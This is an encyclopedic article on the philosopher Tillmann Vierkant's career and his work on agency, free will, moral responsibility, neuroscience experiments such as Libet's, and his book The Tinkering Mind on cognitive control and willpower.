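# Tillmann Vierkant: career and work on agency, free will and responsibility for AI

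## Education, posts and early books

Tillmann Vierkant is a philosopher of mind who studies agency, meaning what it takes to act and how far people control their own actions and thoughts. According to the University of Edinburgh's profile *Tillmann Vierkant*, he is Professor of Neurophilosophy of Agency and Free Will at the university and a Senior Research Associate at its Centre for Technomoral Futures, which studies the ethics of new technology. Neurophilosophers apply findings from brain science to old philosophical questions and examine whether scientists have drawn the right conclusions from those findings. Vierkant wrote *Is the Self Real?* (2003) and *The Tinkering Mind* (2022), a study of how people act on their own thinking. He also edited the German volume *Willenshandlungen* (2008) and, with two Edinburgh colleagues, *Decomposing the Will* (2013).

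Free will is the capacity to choose and act in a way that makes the action really one's own. The traditional puzzle is whether anyone could have it if determinism is true and earlier causes fix everything that happens. Vierkant mostly does not address that puzzle. In the announcement of a public talk, Glasgow Skeptics' *How serious is the zombie challenge to free will?* (2025), he says that neuroscience has little of importance to contribute to it, and turns to whether people have enough conscious control over their actions to be free. A 2022 chapter on his publication list at PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, treats free will as a matter of degree with four components: acting in line with one's intentions, forming them consciously, using reason to do so, and being free from outside interference.

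A person is morally responsible for an action when they can fairly be praised or blamed for it. Many philosophers, lawyers and theologians have held that nobody can be responsible without the freedom to act otherwise. If they are right, evidence against free will is also evidence that blame is unfair.

An intentional action is something a person does to achieve a goal, such as raising an arm to stop a taxi. A reflex can raise the arm in the same way, but no intention guides that movement. Some intentional actions are purely mental, such as doing a sum in one's head.

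Self-control is the ability to stick to what one has decided, or thinks best, when something more tempting comes along. It may take effort in the moment, usually called willpower, or planning ahead, such as keeping no biscuits in the house to avoid snacking.

### From Munich to Edinburgh

Vierkant's documented career begins in 2002 at the Max Planck Institute for Psychological Research in Munich. That May he gave an invited talk there, *Gibt es "das" Selbst* (Is there "the" self, 2002). He also presented a poster, *Free will, three kinds of selves, and moral realism* (2002), at a Munich symposium on the social significance of the will. An October paper in the journal *Psyche* lists the institute as his affiliation.

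The Max Planck Society's catalogue gives his affiliation as "Munich, -2003", but the year probably refers to the institute, so it does not show when he left. The catalogue files the institute under "Prior Institutes", and an entry for Vierkant, Maasen and Prinz gives the same date for all three. *Tillmann Vierkant, Ph.D*, a team page from the research project Neuro Philosophy of Freewill, confirms that he has a doctorate, but neither it nor his Edinburgh profile names the awarding university, the year or the supervisor.

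The other two people in that catalogue entry, the psychologist Wolfgang Prinz and the sociologist Sabine Maasen, became his collaborators. With seven others they took part in a three-year project on willed action, funded by the VolkswagenStiftung, a German research foundation. The project's book is *Willenshandlungen*. Its preface gives the project's length but not its years, though the work was over by 2008.

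By then Vierkant was in Edinburgh, and the book's imprint lists Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) as a second funder. The AHRC paid for the editorial work through a project called CONTACT ("Consciousness in interaction"). According to *CONTACT-Consciousness in interaction*, the project page of the Italian partner, ISTC-CNR, the project questioned the assumption that the brain by itself can explain conscious experience, and looked instead at the embodied brain in its natural and social surroundings. CONTACT was one of five projects in a programme that, by the European Science Foundation's count, brought together 33 research teams from 11 countries.

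The philosopher Andy Clark led Edinburgh's part of CONTACT from 2 October 2006 to 30 July 2010, according to the university's research record for *The extended will* (2013). Clark is best known for defending extended cognition, the thesis that processes outside the skull, such as writing on paper, can be parts of thinking and not only causes of it. Vierkant later asked whether the same holds for willpower.

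Only rough dates are available for his promotions:

- **Lecturer by 2008.** The blurb of *Willenshandlungen* gives this title, and so does the author note to Clark, Kiverstein and Vierkant's *Decomposing the Will* (2013).
- **Senior Lecturer at some point between 2013 and 2022.** He held this rank while writing *The Tinkering Mind*, which came out in October 2022. An author note at The Portobello Bookshop shows that he was by then also working on two interdisciplinary projects, one on the neurophilosophy of free will and one on responsibility in autonomous systems.
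- **Professor by 26 March 2025**, the date of his inaugural lecture in the University of Edinburgh's *Professor Tillmann Vierkant Inaugural Lecture*. The promotion may have come the year before: a University of Edinburgh article with the date 14 October 2024 calls him "Professor" in the text, although the note at its foot still has "Senior Lecturer".

That article concerns advice he gave to the Church of Scotland while he was a lecturer. The Church wanted to know whether neuroscience had undermined free will, and invited him to join its working group on society, religion and technology. In 2011 he helped organise a conference called "It Wasn't Me, It Was My Neurons", and he wrote about half of the group's report. The Church's General Assembly approved all the report's recommendations in 2012. The university presents this as an influence on the Church's laws and policies. That is formally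 correct, but the two recommendations Vierkant helped shape were modest. The Church was to recognise that the implications of neuroscience for free will are more complex than people sometimes suppose, and to keep exploring them.

### Consciousness and the self

Vierkant's 2002 *Psyche* paper, *Zombie-Mary and the Blue Banana*, is about consciousness rather than the will, but he uses the same method in his early books. He takes a question that seems to have one subject and argues that it has two.

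The paper starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something new. Jackson concluded that physics leaves out some facts about experience, and that these facts do not influence behaviour, a position known as epiphenomenalism.

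Vierkant moves the story to a world of zombies, which in this debate are exact physical copies of people that behave just as those people do but have no conscious experience. (The "zombie challenge" of his later work is a different matter, the worry that conscious thought does little to control what we do.) Zombie-Mary cries out in wonder at a red apple just as Mary does, yet her world contains no colour experience for her to discover. Vierkant therefore argues that what makes Mary's astonishment so convincing cannot be a fact about experience that has no effects.

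He then adds a switch with a red and a green side. One side will destroy the world and the other will bring eternal happiness, and Mary is told only which colour does which. Most people feel that she would not know which way to move the switch. In that case Zombie-Mary would not know either, and what she lacks cannot be experience. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that Mary would know, and in his version she spots the trick at once when shown a blue banana. If he is right, Zombie-Mary, who reacts as Mary does, must falsely believe that she has just had a surprising new experience, although by assumption she knows everything about her own perception.

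Vierkant concludes that the Mary story gives epiphenomenalism no independent support. In his view, the story appeals to people because they believe that experience affects what we do, which epiphenomenalism denies. He calls this belief common sense realism and declines to defend it, because it is hard to fit into a scientific picture in which every physical event has a physical cause. He acknowledges that an epiphenomenalist could avoid the contradiction by denying that zombies know or believe anything. He replies only that this option has undesirable side effects, which he does not pursue.

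In *Is the Self Real?* (2003) he asks why our everyday intuitions about the self are so varied and persistent. He answers by drawing two distinctions. The subtitle of his May 2002 talk had already mentioned two distinctions for a better understanding of an opaque concept.

He takes the first distinction, between subject and self-model, from the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. The subject is the one who has experiences and thoughts. The self-model is the picture that a brain builds of the organism it belongs to, including its body, states and history. A model can be a real process in the brain and still be wrong about what it depicts. For example, a self-model could present a person as an inner commander behind all their decisions even if no such commander exists.

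The second distinction is between two perspectives on the self. From the cognitive or organic perspective, the self is something to investigate in a living creature, including how it represents itself, remembers and steers its behaviour. From the social or normative perspective, the self is a person with a standing among other people, who makes promises, owes apologies and takes the blame. Brain research bears directly on the self in the first sense, but it is much less clear that it could show that people never make promises.

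Vierkant argues that the title question needs both distinctions. Metzinger's distinction alone would leave out the role other people play in making someone a self, while the contrast between perspectives would not separate the thinker from the brain's picture of that thinker. Someone who asks whether the self is real may mean any of these things, and the answer may differ for each.

In the next few years he applied these ideas to action. "Owning Intentions and Moral Responsibility" (2005) starts from findings suggesting that we do not consciously control our actions. He argues that narrative consciousness still has a specific role in deciding when we are justified in holding someone responsible. He also contributed a chapter on the self-model and self-determination to Maasen and Sutter's *On willing selves* (2007).

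### *Willenshandlungen* and the two meanings of "will"

Vierkant's *Willenshandlungen* ("willed actions", 2008) was written by four psychologists, three philosophers and three sociologists of knowledge during a noisy debate about free will in the German newspapers. In the preface, for which he was responsible, Vierkant describes that debate as going round in circles. Brain researchers say free will is impossible because brains are deterministic machines. Philosophers and legal scholars object that this is a category mistake, since freedom belongs to the realm of reasons, not physical causes. The brain researchers answer that a reason can affect behaviour only if some brain process represents it.

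The group organised the book around six questions that cut across their disciplines.

| Key question | The group's answer, according to the preface |
|---|---|
| Is willed action the same as goal-directed action? | No. Even amoebas pursue goals in a sense, but we do not credit them with a will. |
| Can consciousness cause behaviour? | Intentional actions and the experience of willing both depend on unconscious mechanisms, but the experience may still have effects. |
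| Is free will compatible with determinism? | It could well be. |
| Who or what is the self in "self-determined"? | There are two classical answers, and the chapter also asks what autonomy means for morality. |
| Does the will really exist? | Yes, provided one does not picture it as Descartes did. |
| Is the will a social phenomenon? | Self-help books suggest that the idea of the will serves to regulate how people live. |

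All six chapters share the claim that the word "will" applies to two different phenomena. In the first sense, an organism has a will if it has a certain complex system of cognitive functions for steering its behaviour. Prinz, who was responsible for the first chapter, adds that we speak of will when an action goes back to an explicit representation of its goal. In the second sense, the will is a social practice in which people ascribe will to one another, and they rely on this practice when they assign responsibility or run a court of law.

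The sociologists' evidence for the second sense came from German advice books of the 1920s and the 1990s. The earlier books told readers to build up a strong will, an inner force that holds on to a goal and resists distraction. Those of the 1990s recommended flexibility and "self-management". The brain is unlikely to have changed much in seventy years, so the comparison tracks a change in what society expected of people. Advice books show what their writers recommended, not how readers behaved. In the preface, Vierkant writes that beliefs about free will certainly affect conduct, but he treats it only as possible that social practices also alter the basic mechanisms of action control. He points to studies that found cultural differences even in fairly basic perception and memory.

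Distinguishing these two senses makes it easier to see what is wrong with calling the will an illusion. The usual argument is that there is no will because unconscious processes have been found to prepare our actions. If "will" means a system for steering behaviour, this finding describes how part of that system works, and a mechanism can be real even if much of it runs unconsciously. If "will" means a social practice, the finding is about something else. Money is a useful comparison, though not one Vierkant uses, because a banknote can be spent even though chemical analysis would find no purchasing power in the paper. The group does accept that one picture of the will is an illusion, the one associated with Descartes in which an immaterial mind gives the body orders. Beyond that, they hold, the will looks like an illusion only to someone who uses the vocabulary of one level to talk about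 the other.

This reply works better for the cognitive sense than for the social one. Vierkant argues that because ascriptions of will have real effects on people's lives, the social will cannot be an illusion. But a practice can have real effects and still rest on a mistake, as witch trials did. If we blame people because we believe they consciously control what they do, and that belief is false, the institution of blame still exists but loses its justification. The reply needs a further argument that responsibility does not depend on the kind of control the experiments cast doubt on. The search for such an argument had already begun in the 2005 article. The preface leaves the matter open, noting that members of the group disagreed about which sense is the core of the concept and about whether the social description can be translated into a cognitive one.

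Vierkant returned to the social side of the will in his 2025 inaugural lecture, "The Four Faces of Volition". The abstract describes this dimension as missing from his earlier work, "a significant lacuna". The description fits his distinction between choice and control as two faces of the will, but the social dimension was already central to both early books.

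## Conscious will and the findings of cognitive science

Five years after *Willenshandlungen*, Vierkant returned to the science of the will in *Decomposing the Will* (2013), a collection of 17 papers. He wrote the introduction with his co-editors, Julian Kiverstein and Andy Clark. Their theme is the zombie challenge, which has three steps:

1. People have free will only if they consciously control their actions.
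2. Experiments suggest that unconscious processes start and steer much of what people do, and that consciousness contributes little.
3. Therefore people have much less free will than they suppose, and perhaps none.

The argument does not mention determinism. Philosophers who are confident that we could be free in a deterministic world still have to answer it.

### The experiments behind the challenge

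The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet did the best-known of these experiments in the 1980s. He asked people to watch a dot moving round a clock and flex their right wrist whenever they wished. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of brain activity known as the readiness potential, and afterwards people reported when they had first felt the urge to move. According to Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, the build-up began on average 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, but people placed the urge only 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain decides to act about a third of a second before the person knows about it.

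John-Dylan Haynes, a neuroscientist in Berlin, describes later work of this kind in *Decomposing the Will*. Researchers could predict from brain activity whether someone would press a left or right button, several seconds before the person was aware of having decided. The predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner drew on a different kind of evidence in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002). Some of it came from facilitated communication, in which a helper holds the hand of a person with a speech-impairing condition over a keyboard. People who had never communicated before seemed to type whole sentences, but the helpers were controlling the typing without realising it.

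Wegner also ran an experiment with Thalia Wheatley on the opposite error, feeling that you did something you did not do. A participant and a confederate of the researchers together moved a cursor over a screen full of small pictures. Sometimes the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop on a picture. Participants rated these stops as more intended if they had heard the picture's name shortly beforehand. Even when they were free to stop the cursor themselves, their average rating was only 56 out of 100, according to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*. Wegner compared the feeling of willing an action to a compass reading, which indicates something about a ship's course but does not steer the ship.

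These findings show that people can be wrong about when they decided and about whether they acted at all. Mele argues that neither Libet nor Wegner justifies the much stronger claim that conscious intentions never cause actions. Libet's participants had no reason to prefer one moment to another, and he had told them to be spontaneous. Even if they did decide unconsciously, it would not follow that people do so when they are weighing up a job offer or are tempted to cheat on their taxes. A conscious intention can also cause an action even if an earlier brain event caused the intention, just as a burning fuse causes a firecracker to explode even though someone had to light the fuse. Mele also objects to Wegner's assumption that either conscious will or automatic processes must produce all our actions, because many actions may need both.

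### Breaking the will into parts

*Decomposing the Will* also rejects the choice between a conscious self that controls action and a zombie whose consciousness plays no part in it. It treats the will as a set of connected functions and examines what consciousness contributes to each. These functions include starting a movement, planning ahead, stopping oneself, settling conflicts between desires and sensing that an action is one's own. A finding about one function need not hold for the others.

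The contributors propose several functions for consciousness. Ezequiel Morsella, Tara Dennehy and John Bargh suggest that it enables competing action-producing systems to exchange information, while Nico Frijda suggests that it resolves conflicts between emotional inclinations. Vierkant's chapter is about deliberately managing one's own mind, the subject of his later book. Mele examines another proposed function, consciously vetoing an urge at the last moment, and finds insufficient evidence that people can do this.

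Shepherd (2015), in *Conscious Control over Action*, shows how the strategy can work by separating the executive side of control, which includes making and revising plans, from the implementational side, which turns a fairly definite goal into movement. In a sword fight, Peter Pan has to lunge, duck and adjust his grip, but also notice when his plan for beating Captain Hook is failing. Nonconscious processes contribute a great deal to such actions. Shepherd nevertheless finds it hard to name any reasonably sophisticated action to which consciousness contributes nothing, and he considers the zombie challenges overblown.

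The philosopher Marcela Herdova, who reviewed Clark and colleagues' volume in 2013, thinks the editors concede too much to the challenge at the start. The editors write that most compatibilists, who hold that free will and determinism can both be real, seem to assume that the control needed for freedom is conscious. Herdova replies that leading compatibilist theories rarely mention consciousness. They require that a person can respond to reasons, which people may do without being conscious of those reasons. She also disputes the editors' suggestion that the conscious self would make no difference if it did not initiate actions. Someone can consciously decide today to do something tomorrow, or form a habit on purpose, and the later action may then start automatically.

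Her second objection is convincing, and it fits the editors' own strategy because it separates planning an action from starting it. Her first objection means that the editors still need to explain why consciousness matters for freedom if freedom depends on responding to reasons.

### Freedom and responsibility in a survey

If responsibility requires freedom, Libet's experiments threaten both. In *Responsibility Without Freedom?*, Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues (2019) investigated whether lay people think responsibility requires freedom. An earlier study by Deutschländer, Haynes and Michael Pauen had found that lay people consider actions most free when they are done without deliberation. The 2019 survey also covered responsibility.

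The researchers recruited 133 people through university mailing lists. Their average age was 25, and two thirds had never thought about free will before. Each read eight short stories about a man called Matthias, which varied in three ways:

- **Deliberation.** Matthias either ponders carefully or acts spontaneously.
- **Choice.** His two options are either very different or identical.
- **Consequences.** He either signs a long-term job contract or takes a pen to write an unimportant note.

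One group rated only how free each action was, from 0 to 100, and the other rated only how responsible Matthias was, so that respondents would not guess the purpose of the study. The table gives the average of the four published means for each kind of action.

| | Freedom | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias deliberates | 64.3 | 88.0 |
| Matthias acts spontaneously | 72.2 | 72.3 |

Deliberation made Matthias seem more responsible but less free. Both differences were statistically significant, though the effect on responsibility was about twice as large (standardised effect size 0.56, against 0.26 for freedom). Responsibility ratings were also higher overall, but the researchers warn that the two groups may have used the scale differently.

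Vierkant and colleagues also report that consequences raised ratings of responsibility and left freedom unchanged. Their published means do not show this rise in responsibility, which averages 79.7 across the stories with consequences and 80.6 without. The means do differ by type of choice, at 83.4 for identical options and 76.9 for different ones, although the text reports that choice had no discernible effect. Swapped labels for these two factors could explain the mismatch and would not affect the result for deliberation.

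The researchers connect that result with semi-compatibilism, the view that determinism is compatible with responsibility even if it rules out freedom. Semi-compatibilists separate the two because they think responsibility depends on being able to respond to reasons. The respondents' ratings fit this view, but nobody asked them about determinism, and Vierkant and his co-authors doubt that most people have settled opinions on it.

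The ratings also do not show that people accept responsibility without any freedom. The average freedom score for deliberate actions was still 64, and no story described an agent who was plainly unfree. Freedom could be necessary for responsibility even if higher responsibility ratings sometimes go with lower freedom ratings. Similarly, a fire needs oxygen, but one with plenty of fuel can burn hotter than a small one with more air. To test whether freedom is necessary, researchers would have to ask the same people about cases in which it is missing.

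It is also unclear what respondents understood by "free". Someone who agonises over two identical pens may seem less free only in the sense of being less relaxed. The researchers raise a similar doubt about responsibility, because being responsible for more when more is at stake is not the same as being more responsible.

The sample was small, young and highly educated, and judgements of this kind vary between countries. *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* reports a survey at 21 sites, in which 82% of participants said that a wrongdoer acted freely although he had no alternative, and most also blamed him. In this survey, judgements of freedom and blame went together, and respondents in Asia ascribed less freedom and less blame than those in Europe, the Middle East or the Americas.

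Philosophers have good reason to take such surveys seriously. They often appeal to common intuitions, and a theory that ignores what people mean by "free will" may be about something else. But popular views do not decide which theory is true, as *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* makes clear, and Vierkant and colleagues agree. They warn only that it may not be intuitive to treat freedom as necessary for responsibility, and do not ask philosophers to stop doing so.

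They then apply their result to Libet's experiments. Some philosophers consider these experiments irrelevant because, they say, flexing a wrist for no reason is hardly an exercise of free will. The survey suggests that lay people would count such an action as free. But because lay people link responsibility to deliberation, Vierkant and his co-authors conclude that Libet-style experiments "do not speak to the issue of responsibility". This conclusion goes further than their data. Respondents still held Matthias responsible when he acted spontaneously, giving him an average responsibility rating of 72.

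### Unconscious influences on decisions

In 2019 Vierkant also joined the Neurophilosophy of Free Will project, led by the neuroscientist Uri Maoz at Chapman University in California. The four-year project brought together eight neuroscientists and nine philosophers, with $7.04 million from the John Templeton Foundation and two Fetzer organisations, according to Chapman University's *Brain Institute Receives Over $7 Million for Research on Neurophilosophy*. The John Templeton Foundation says Maoz deliberately included both sceptics about conscious intentions, such as Haynes, and researchers with more confidence in them, such as Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University.

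The team planned to address the weakness in Libet's design that Mele criticises. For example, they would compare brain activity when people raise a hand at random with activity when their choice of hand decides which charity receives a donation.

*Free will without consciousness?* (Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues, 2022) takes a different approach to the problem. Vierkant is the tenth of twelve authors, so the article is evidence of a position he shares rather than one he developed alone. A joint Templeton and Fetzer grant supported the article.

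The authors agree that brain activity related to a decision can precede the conscious experience of deciding. They do not agree on what this means for freedom, and describe the controversy as ongoing. They add that, on some views, neuroscience could never settle whether determinism is true. Most of the article concerns behavioural studies in which something irrelevant influences a decision without the person realising it, evidence they think philosophers have neglected.

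They classify about 60 papers. In some, researchers changed how they presented the options, for instance by making organ donation the default. Others concerned irrelevant information, such as a defendant's race, or the state of the person deciding, such as a surgeon's tiredness at the end of the day. In a further group, the influence was an image shown too briefly for people to see consciously.

Much of this evidence is weak, as Mudrik and colleagues acknowledge. Two large studies, with more than 5,000 participants in total, failed to replicate "ego depletion", the idea that using self-control leaves less of it for later. A famous finding that judges grant parole more often after a meal may instead reflect the order of cases, since prisoners with lawyers were heard first in each session. Mudrik and colleagues therefore ask whether the findings would threaten free will if they were sound.

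To answer it, they distinguish several things a person might be unaware of. A shopper may know that a product was in the middle of the shelf and that she chose it, yet not know that its position influenced her. In most of the studies, people were unaware of this connection between an influence and their decision.

The authors give two reasons why such ignorance could matter, which help address the gap Herdova found in the 2013 argument. Consciousness may give people control, since it is hard to reconsider a decision without knowing one has made it. It may also help them recognise and respond to reasons. Both abilities come in degrees, so freedom can too. A judge whose sentence partly reflects a defendant's race may still be responding to the danger he poses. Her decision is then less free than it could have been, but still free to some degree. Vierkant and Jonathan Hall also treat freedom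 as a matter of degree in their 2022 chapter, which Oxford University Press lists among neuroscientists' questions for philosophers.

The survey respondents seem to have had a very different view of freedom. They rated Matthias as less free when he thought about his reasons, whereas Mudrik and her co-authors count responding to reasons in favour of freedom. The 2022 article defends something closer to what the respondents called responsibility. More recent research has not removed the ambiguity. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) describes a definition of voluntary action that includes both spontaneity and responsiveness to reasons, and notes that most neuroscientific studies have examined only one of these features at a time.

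Mudrik and colleagues also say it would count against freedom if an invisible image made people choose against their conscious preferences in a decision that mattered to them, even after they had learned of its effect. It would also count against freedom if people knew about a nudge and had reason to resist it, but could not. None of the studies they reviewed shows either. They conclude that people are usually free to a significant degree, because they can at least sometimes resist influences that go against their preferences and reasons. Learning about a bias can even make people freer if it helps them get round it.

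This conclusion depends on an ability that the studies mostly did not measure. The authors say it is an open question how far people can resist unconscious influences, so their optimism rests partly on a lack of evidence to the contrary. In *The Tinkering Mind against Free Will*, Huang asks the more basic question of where the ability to resist comes from and whether it begins with anything the person actively does. The 2022 article leaves this open, since its authors assume that free will is possible and ask only how unconscious influences might limit it.

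## The Tinkering Mind: can we control our own thinking?

The subject of Vierkant's main book, *The Tinkering Mind* (2022), is close to Huang's question of whether resisting an influence ever begins with something a person actively does. The book is about epistemic agency, which is agency exercised for cognitive purposes, such as deliberating to reach a belief. It grew out of a puzzle about cognitive control, psychologists' term for deliberately steering one's own thinking. Vierkant explains in *What is The Tinkering Mind about?* that people often describe cognitive control as voluntary, as a form of cognition and as a way of acquiring new beliefs. Together, these descriptions suggest that we can acquire beliefs voluntarily, which he and most other philosophers deny.

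They accept doxastic involuntarism, the view that nobody can acquire a belief simply by deciding to, because beliefs follow the evidence. Levy (2019), in *What is 'Mental Action'?*, gives the example of multiplying 233 by 57. Someone working this out on paper might split 57 into 50 and 7, multiply 233 by each to get 11,650 and 1,631, and add these to get 13,281. She does all of this intentionally, but she does not then decide to believe that the answer is 13,281. Once she has checked her working, she simply believes it, and no reward could make her believe that the answer is 14,000.

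Many people told Vierkant that his puzzle was only a confusion of terms. They said that cognitive control is the process of doing the sum, while acquiring the belief is an event at the end, so the process can be voluntary even if acquiring the belief is not. He accepts this solution but argues that it has a surprising drawback.

### Strawson and Hieronymi

Vierkant contrasts two views of mental action. The philosopher Galen Strawson holds that we do very little in our own minds. If the person doing the sum intended to judge that the answer is 13,281, her intention would already have to contain the answer, and she would have nothing left to judge. The answer must first come to mind, which is something that happens to her. She can start the sum, concentrate and return to it when her attention wanders, but Strawson calls such acts merely "catalytic" and writes that the rest is "waiting for content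 to come to mind".

Seli (2017) notes that Strawson would count trying as an action, but not deciding, judging, accepting, calculating or reasoning. Levy adds that Strawson makes an exception for some decisions in which neither option has better reasons behind it. Strawson calls any other decision a "distinctively rational reflex", a phrase Wu quotes in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*. Carruthers, by contrast, argues in *Mental actions* that many more mental processes look like actions once we recognise how varied ordinary actions are.

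Pamela Hieronymi agrees with Strawson that nobody judges at will, but she does not conclude that judging is passive. The person doing the sum forms a belief by settling for herself what 233 times 57 is. Hieronymi calls this non-voluntary control over beliefs and intentions evaluative control. She contrasts it with managerial control, in which we intentionally act on our own minds as we would on an object, for example by writing down 11,650 so as not to forget it. Vierkant calls such managerial acts tinkering.

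On Hieronymi's account, managerial control always depends on evaluative control. The person must first form the intention to write the numbers down, and afterwards she must still work out what they come to. So although Strawson and Hieronymi disagree about whether judging is something we do, both give intentional action a supporting role. In *Precis for The Tinkering Mind*, Vierkant does not say who is right, because his argument needs only the point on which they agree.

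### The argument

It can be set out in six steps:

1. Deliberation is intentional action. The person chooses to do the sum and how to go about it.
2. Acquiring a belief is never an intentional action. She cannot decide to believe that the answer is 13,281.
3. Deliberation is therefore not the event of acquiring a belief. At most it belongs to the process that leads there.
4. If cognition consists only of such events, deliberation prepares cognition without being cognition. If deliberation is cognition, then intentional acts can be parts of cognition.
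5. Intentional acts play the same functional role inside the head and on paper. Silently repeating "11,650" and writing it down both keep the number available for the next step.
6. So if intentional acts in the head can be parts of cognition, acts on paper can be too, and extended cognition is true.

The conclusion is conditional. Vierkant is sympathetic to extended cognition but does not claim to have proved it. Someone who rejects it can accept every step of the argument and conclude that deliberation is not cognition, but must then say that a person absorbed in a difficult sum is mostly preparing to think rather than thinking. Many psychologists also distinguish a fast, automatic "system 1" from a slow, controlled "system 2", and Vierkant argues that if extended cognition is false, judgements cannot belong to system 2.

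Vierkant assumes the second step because most philosophers accept it. The fourth needs more support, since it is not obvious that an act which leads to a belief can be part of thinking. To support it, he borrows an argument about feedback loops from defenders of extended cognition. The person looks at 11,650, works out what is left to multiply, writes 1,631 underneath, and notices that her columns do not line up. What she writes depends on what she has just thought and affects what she thinks next. Vierkant argues that deliberate acts and the beliefs that come to us depend on each other in the same way, even when someone does the whole sum in their head.

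Critics reply that a cause of a process need not be part of it. In Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa's example, the surface of a bowling alley helps a spinning ball knock down the pins, but the spinning does not extend into the alley. Levy answers that the ball and alley do not keep producing new material for each other to work on. He contrasts this with someone using a map to plan a drive from Bilbao to San Sebastián. She traces part of a route, sees that it misses a pretty town, changes the route and then notices other places she had not considered. It would be artificial to say that she plans only when she looks away from the map.

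Levy's reply shows that the thinking is hard to separate from the tracing, but not quite that the tracing is thinking, because two different things can be hard to separate. Vierkant does not need to win this dispute, since he needs only the fifth step, that whatever we say about acts on paper we must also say about similar acts in the head.

That step can also be challenged, because a number repeated silently is lost as soon as attention slips, unlike one written on paper. Whether the two methods have the same function depends on how much detail we include in describing them, and Vierkant acknowledged in earlier work that many critics of extended cognition raise this kind of objection. Still, anyone who relies on it has to explain why storing a number should count as thinking only if the method is fragile and tiring.

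The fifth step supports a fairly modest conclusion. In the best-known argument for the extended mind, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook, and claim that some of his beliefs are literally in the notebook. Levy defends only the extension of acts. He says the act of calculating can extend onto the paper even if the belief that 233 times 57 is 13,281 does not. This avoids some common objections, such as that the notebook would have to be part of Otto. It also means that Vierkant's argument, so far as it rests on Levy's comparison, supports extended thinking but not extended belief.

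Levy himself uses the comparison differently. He suggests that Strawson's opponents could argue that a person doing a sum in her head is acting, because she can carry on or stop, the same control she has when doing a sum on paper, where she is plainly acting. Strawson could reply that stopping and starting is all he ever allowed. Levy's broader aim is to show that the distinction between mental and bodily action does not matter much.

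### Choice

Vierkant had been working with Hieronymi's distinction for about a decade. In "Managerial Control and Free Mental Agency", his chapter in the 2013 volume he edited with Clark and colleagues, he argued that managerial control is central to free agency. According to Herdova's review, he also argued that it requires meta-representation, the ability to think about mental states as mental states. He later gave up that claim.

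The change came in *Choice in a two systems world* (Vierkant 2018), which starts from a puzzle about choosing. If a choice is just the result of weighing reasons, there seems to be nothing left for the person to do. The philosopher Richard Holton had proposed that people choose when they cannot tell which option is better. On his account, they consciously just pick one, as they might pick a tin from a shelf of identical tins, but information they are unaware of guides the choice. One of his examples is a fireman who sees nothing unusual about a small house fire, feels strongly that he should get out, and leaves minutes before the house collapses.

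Vierkant objects that the fireman is not picking at random, even from his own point of view, because he is following a hunch. He also points out that choosing is often hard work, which would be odd if the options felt equal, since picking at random is easy. In his view the effort goes into keeping one's mind on the question and then stopping oneself from reopening it. Both are intentional acts of managerial control, and an earlier, usually unconscious judgement prompts them.

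But managerial control was supposed to be directed at one's own mind, whereas people who are choosing normally think about their options. Vierkant found an answer in experiments on macaques by David Smith and colleagues. The monkeys had to judge whether a screen was densely or sparsely filled, with 1,500 pixels as the dividing line. They got food for a right answer and had to wait after a wrong one. A third button gave them a new screen with neither food nor a wait, and they learned to use it efficiently. The experimenters took this to show that the monkeys were monitoring their own uncertainty.

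Vierkant thinks it is right to doubt that macaques have any concept of uncertainty. But he needs only the weaker claim that an animal can regulate its own thinking without thinking of it as thinking. He therefore widened the definition so that an intentional act is managerial if its function is to control an attitude, whether or not the person has that aim in mind.

The book's argument benefits from this change. A child who writes a small 2 above the next column is thinking about the sum, not the limits of her memory. If managerial control required meta-representation, her act would be hard to count as an example. The wider definition easily includes it, but makes managerial control less like Hieronymi's original idea of treating one's mind as an object. The definition also depends heavily on what "function" means. Turning on a light changes what a person believes about the room, and Vierkant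 would need to say when an act like that counts as managing the mind.

### Odysseus and willpower

The second half of the book applies the argument to self-control. Vierkant (2014) had already argued in *Mental Muscles and the Extended Will* that people who resist temptation with the mind alone use the same kind of control as Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without sailing to his death. Most people would call what Odysseus did a clever trick and keep the word "willpower" for purely mental resistance.

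Vierkant begins with Holton's account of willpower. A woman drives to a pub, having resolved to drink no more than the legal limit. As the evening goes on, she thinks of reasons for another glass, such as the short drive home and the quiet roads. According to Holton, she keeps her resolution by refusing to reopen the question, and she does this by rehearsal, silently repeating her reasons for stopping. Holton's evidence includes research on ego depletion that is now in doubt, but Vierkant's argument requires only that people rehearse on purpose.

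If it is, then it cannot also be an open-minded weighing of the evidence, because nobody judges at will. The woman is arranging her thoughts to avoid reaching a conclusion she expects to regret. Odysseus uses ropes for the same purpose. In *Response to Commentaries*, Vierkant says that all these strategies, from the weakest to the strongest, are "made of the same stuff", which is intentional rather than evaluative agency.

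The sum has the same structure. Repeating a number silently and writing it down both help the next step go well, but neither is the step at which the person sees the answer. Rehearsing reasons and tying knots are also preparations. The main difference is that the person doing the sum wants to help her judgement, while Odysseus wants to stop his from taking effect.

One objection is that willpower is more flexible than external ties. If someone locks the fridge and gives a friend the key, the cake stays locked up even when hungry relatives arrive. Vierkant answers that the person could ring the friend, and that some external ties are easy to adjust. For example, music can distract someone from the cake for exactly as long as it lasts.

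Vierkant discusses responsibility using a fictional man called Karl, who behaves well but enjoys pictures of people being tortured. Karl thinks he is not responsible for this feeling because he cannot will it away. Vierkant replies that Karl could go to a therapist. Therapy is an indirect way to change a feeling, but so is willpower. If being able to suppress the feeling would make Karl responsible for it, having the opportunity to get rid of it in another way should too.

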